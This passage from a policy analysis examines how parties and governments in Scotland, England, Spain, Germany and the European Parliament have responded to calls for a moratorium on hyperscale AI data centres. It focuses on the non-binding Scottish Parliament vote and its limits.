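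None of these parties has made voluntary commitments its main policy. The clearest example of such a policy is the Commission's draft agreement with the industry.

### How the demand reached the Scottish Parliament

In December 2025, the countryside charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which later published the coalition's launch statement, asked Scottish ministers for a pause. Its director describes the request in *Celebrating a big win and planning what comes next* (Jones, 2026). The charity wanted the government to use the pause to publish an analysis of how data centres would affect the grid, energy prices and climate targets, write planning guidance, and require an environmental impact assessment for every hyperscale project. These steps are easy to check, unlike the coalition's condition for ending a pause.

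The Scottish Greens took up the cause in June. Ariane Burgess, one of their members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs), lodged a motion on 19 June, *Recognising Concerns Over Hyperscale Data Centre Plans* (Burgess, 2026). The motion welcomed machine learning and supported a 39 MW supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. The party evidently objects more to the size and number of the commercial projects than to computing itself.

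On their campaign page, *Stop hyper-scale data centres in Scotland*, the Scottish Greens count 24 proposals that could draw up to 6,000 MW, more than one and a half times Scotland's peak demand. Developers will probably not build them all, but if the list shrank as much as Ohio Power's did, the remaining 2,600 MW would still be about two thirds of the current peak.

The Greens also have a good argument based on existing planning rules. Scottish ministers decide on any power station above 50 MW, while local councils decide on data centres that may consume several times as much. The national planning framework gives priority to "green" data centres without defining them, and it was prepared before ChatGPT appeared. The party's claim that data centres forced three London boroughs to freeze house building is weaker, because the freeze was temporary.

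In July the SNP's National Council, which debates policy between party conferences, also backed a halt. This mattered more than the Greens' support because the SNP governs Scotland, so the party was now asking its own ministers to act. The SNP has 57 MSPs, eight short of a majority, according to Data Centre Review's *SNP backs calls for temporary ban on AI data centre developments*. The First Minister promised to examine the issue as a priority but did not agree to a pause, according to the Scottish Greens' *New York AI data centre pause sets crucial example*. The Greens wanted him to follow New York, which had just introduced a one-year statewide pause on new developments needing 50 MW or more.

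The Greens also list Edinburgh and East Ayrshire councils as supporters, reporting in *SNP National Council right to back halt to hyperscale data centres* that both had called on the Scottish Government to impose a moratorium. Data Centre Review describes the Edinburgh vote more cautiously, as a step towards exploring a temporary ban. Edinburgh councillors were worried that nobody had defined a "green" data centre, and their vote did not stop any project.

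### What MSPs voted for

The Greens used their debating time on 16 September to propose a moratorium on planning applications for new hyperscale data centres, to last until Scotland had a new strategy and updated guidance. Every other party proposed changes, but according to Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Making sense of the Scottish Parliament vote on data centres* (2026), only Labour's included a delay to planning decisions.

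MSPs then passed a combined text that replaced the Greens' wording. The SNP, Labour and the Liberal Democrats voted for it, and the Conservatives and Reform UK voted against. The Greens, who had asked for a moratorium, abstained.

*Parliament votes to pause data centre applications until guidance is in place* (Jones, 2026) reproduces the full text. MSPs called for national guidance within 12 months and said they believed there should be "no decisions on planning or consenting" on these applications before then. They also wanted a clear industrial strategy to maximise the economic benefits of AI data centres, so a party could vote for the pause and still want many more data centres afterwards.

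A vote against is just as hard to interpret, because the text also covered tax, community benefit schemes and the regulation of AI, and a Conservative might have objected to any of these. But neither the Conservatives nor Reform had proposed a pause in their own amendments.

The Scottish text is more precise than the coalition's demand about which stage of a project would be paused and for how long. The pause would apply to planning decisions, so work on approved sites could continue, and it would last until the government published its guidance. Hannah Mary Goodlad, the minister responsible for planning, promised the guidance by the end of the year. On that schedule, the pause would last about 106 days, well short of the 180-day minimum that the AI Now Institute recommends.

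The demand's weak point is that it doesn't set a size limit. MSPs asked ministers to halt decisions on hyperscale data centres and, in the same text, to define "hyperscale". That morning, ministers had made environmental impact assessments compulsory for data centres above 50 MW, and the same figure could serve as the threshold. The Scottish proposals average 250 MW, so a 50 MW limit would probably cover most of them. The Edinburgh supercomputer would fall below it.

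### Did Scotland impose a moratorium?

The vote in Scotland on hyperscale data centres was not binding, although headlines such as Euronews' *Scotland puts brakes on hyperscale AI data centre boom* (2026) suggested that Scotland had imposed a pause. Business Quarter's *Scotland pauses hyperscale data centre decisions* (2026) explained that the move stopped short of a permanent moratorium, but the more important limit is that nobody was bound by it.

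Such a resolution puts political pressure on ministers but doesn't change planning law. Councils still have legal deadlines for deciding applications, and a developer who gets no decision in time can appeal. A council that delayed its decision, as the Parliament wanted, could therefore lose the power to decide the application.

Ministers could have prevented this by calling in the applications, or taking the decisions themselves. Jones asked them to do so at once for the projects closest to a decision. The government repeatedly said that approvals before Christmas were "unlikely", but Friends of the Earth Scotland found that ministers refused to use their powers to rule them out. MSPs asked about this again the day after the vote.

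Campaigners disagree about how much they won. Jones thinks the Labour wording had the same effect as the Greens' original and rejects reports that nothing had changed. Friends of the Earth Scotland welcomed a significant step forward but called the text "watered down concessions". Jones is right about the wording, since a halt to decisions until guidance exists is a moratorium. But the halt needed an authority to impose it, and the ministers who endorsed the text chose to rely on delay. The compulsory environmental assessment has more legal force, although it doesn't stop a project either.

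The pause may end soon anyway. On 8 December, Holyrood's *Government moves to ‘significantly limit’ large-scale data centres* (2026) reported that new guidance would allow large sites only if they met "green" requirements. If the requirements are strict, Scotland will have replaced a short, informal pause with lasting conditions in about three months. Developers that meet them will be able to build, which would satisfy many of the MSPs who voted for the text but not campaigners who want fewer data centres.

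### The Greens in England and Labour's two positions

On 28 August, Zack Polanski, leader of the Green Party of England and Wales, called for a pause on new data centre approvals, after the government approved the data centre at Brick Lane in east London that residents had protested against in February. He wanted "basically a moratorium other than local scale data centres for the local community" (Barber, 2026, *Greens call for pause on new data centre approvals*). He also wanted stricter environmental rules and more say for local people.

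Polanski did not say how big a local-scale data centre could be. It is also unclear which stage of development he would pause. Barber describes a pause on approvals, while Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres* (2026) reports that Polanski urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to pause construction. A pause on approvals would come too late for the Brick Lane project, which had already been approved, but a pause on construction could still stop it.

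His main argument was about water, at a time when three quarters of the country was in drought. Data centres have counted as critical national infrastructure since 2024, and the Greens fear that this could give them priority over households in a shortage. The government replied that data centres would not automatically get priority, which leaves open what officials would do in a severe drought.

A government spokesperson told the BBC that a pause "would be a disaster for jobs and national security". Any jobs lost would mainly be in temporary construction work, because data centres have few permanent staff.

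Less than three weeks later, Scottish Labour drafted the pause that the Scottish Parliament adopted. Labour could hold both positions because planning is devolved and the party governs in London but is in opposition in Edinburgh. Scottish Labour would not have to explain the pause to investors, and the debate let it show that the SNP government had left councils without guidance.

The SNP, by contrast, was in government. In July its National Council called for a halt, but its ministers, who would have had to impose one and defend it in court, avoided doing so. This suggests that a party's support for a moratorium is a fairly weak guide to what it would do in office.

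Local opposition gives politicians another reason to get involved. Susan Murray, a Liberal Democrat MP, surveyed her constituents about a data centre that Apatura Energy wants to build at Westerhill. In her *Statement on the Proposed Data Centre in Westerhill* (Murray, 2026), she reports that the vast majority of respondents opposed it, and criticises the SNP for promoting green data centres without defining them. People who answer a survey about a local project are mostly those who care about it, so her result is weak evidence of opinion across Scotland. But it helps explain why many MSPs spoke about projects in their own constituencies during the September debate.

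### Zaragoza and the Spanish parties

On 12 November, five days after the demonstration in Zaragoza, Spain, the city council rejected a proposal to ask the government of Aragon for a moratorium. The PP and the far-right party Vox voted against it, according to Europa Press' *El Ayuntamiento de Zaragoza rechaza pedir al Gobierno de Aragón una moratoria* (2026). The two parties won 19 of the council's 31 seats in 2023, which gave them enough votes to defeat it.

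A vote in favour would have sent a request to the regional government but would not have stopped any building. That government speeds up permits for data centres and was about to fight the national government for regulating them. The defeat still matters to the campaign because Aragon is where Spanish opposition to data centres is best known, and the parties that control planning there rejected the demand.

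Spain's main parties disagree about the conditions for building data centres, not about whether to pause construction. Óscar López, the Socialist minister for digital affairs, said in August that he wanted "more data centres, but only the best". The headline of El Español's *Óscar López descarta moratorias al 'decretazo' de los centros de datos* (2026) says he ruled out *moratorias*, but the word seems to refer to delays to the government's decree on data centres, which the industry opposed, rather than to the campaigners' demand.

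The cabinet approved the decree on 20 November, nine days before the general election. Público's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) reports that 15 GW of data centres in Spain already have permits and another 20 GW are in the queue. A moratorium on new permits would not affect those 15 GW, which exceed the 12.4 GW that the Commission counts in the whole EU today. Many of the permitted projects may never open, but such a moratorium would still have little effect for several years.

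The PP leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, has said he will repeal the decree. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have challenged it in the Supreme Court, and the industry association and the government of Aragon have also appealed, according to El Salto's *El PP, la patronal y las grandes tecnológicas se mueven para tumbar* (2026). All this happened within days of the decree taking effect. Campaigners for a moratorium may therefore have to spend the coming months defending a measure that many consider too weak.

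### The Greens in the European Parliament

The Greens/EFA group, which brings together Greens and regionalist parties, responded quickly to the November protests. On 10 November, Maria Ohisalo of Finland and Kim van Sparrentak of the Netherlands held a public webinar. The group's invitation, *Big Tech Data Centers*, promised a discussion of projects and protests in their two countries and of "their plan to make sure big tech data centers do no harm".

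The group then built a tool that helps citizens answer the Commission's consultation on minimum standards by 14 December. On Greens/EFA's *Keep data centers under control*, 18 members from ten countries demand that data centres do not push up energy prices, take water from families and farmers, or threaten nature.

Neither page mentions a moratorium, and the group does not appear to have called for one. The consultation page is weak evidence of its view, because the Commission was asking about minimum standards and a pause would have been an odd answer. The webinar is stronger evidence because it was not limited to that question. It took place three days after the protests, for an audience likely to include opponents of data centres, and the group still advertised a plan to prevent harm rather than a pause.

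Read literally, the demand on energy prices could come close to a freeze on large new data centres in a country like Ireland, where almost any such centre will raise the price in some hours. Efficiency standards for each site cannot prevent these increases, so the group would need a different law to get what it asks for.

CADA could be that law. The German Green Alexandra Geese is one of its shadow rapporteurs, the MEPs who negotiate a proposal for their political groups, so she would be well placed to propose a pause. When Schmidt and Joyner published their emissions figures in December, she accused the Commission of sacrificing its climate goals "on the altar of Big Tech". Her criticism supports stricter limits, but she did not ask for construction to stop.

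The two members who drafted Parliament's report on CADA have also favoured conditions rather than a pause, chiefly a duty to consult residents before a government designates an acceleration zone. Euronews reported on 11 November that other members wanted the act to help Europe's technology industry grow. A pause would be hard to reconcile with that aim unless it exempted European providers, which EU law might not allow.

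### Petitions and polls

In Germany, the clearest sign of party positions is the response to AlgorithmWatch's petition, which had more than 160,000 signatures. Members of parliament from the SPD, the Greens and the Left accepted it, while the CDU/CSU declined to, according to Turki.

The petition opposed the government's plan to relax the Energy Efficiency Act, so a politician could agree with all of it and still want Germany to double its data centre capacity. Accepting it therefore does not mean backing a freeze, or even committing to the petition's own demand. The SPD, for example, belongs to the coalition whose cabinet agreed the bill in June.

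The CDU/CSU's refusal is more informative because it fits the party's other positions. Julian Bothe of AlgorithmWatch told Turki that the CDU/CSU wanted to weaken the sustainability rules even further than the bill would. Bothe is campaigning against the party on this issue, but the party's leader, Friedrich Merz, heads the government that proposed the bill.

The Scottish Greens' petition is smaller but asks directly for a moratorium. It had 22,266 supporters, equal to about 0.4% of Scotland's population, while the larger petition's supporters equalled about 0.2% of Germany's. The comparison is rough because people can sign from elsewhere and the party also uses the Scottish page to recruit supporters. Still, it suggests that a demand for a pause can attract as much interest as a demand to keep efficiency rules, at least where people live near the proposed sites.

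The YouGov and Savanta opinion polls give parties more reason to support local consent and strict limits than a moratorium. They found large majorities for local votes, strict environmental limits and new renewable power. Someone who favours any of these could be for or against a moratorium, so the results do not show how many voters support the coalition's demand.

The Scottish Parliament took up the idea of local consent, agreeing that decisions on hyperscale data centres must be based on "community consent". That requirement could affect developers more than the pause itself. The pause ends when the guidance appears, but if the guidance gave residents a right to refuse, they could turn down a data centre that met every environmental standard. MSPs did not say how a community would give its consent. If residents were only consulted and the council could ignore the result, they would have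 little more say than they have now.
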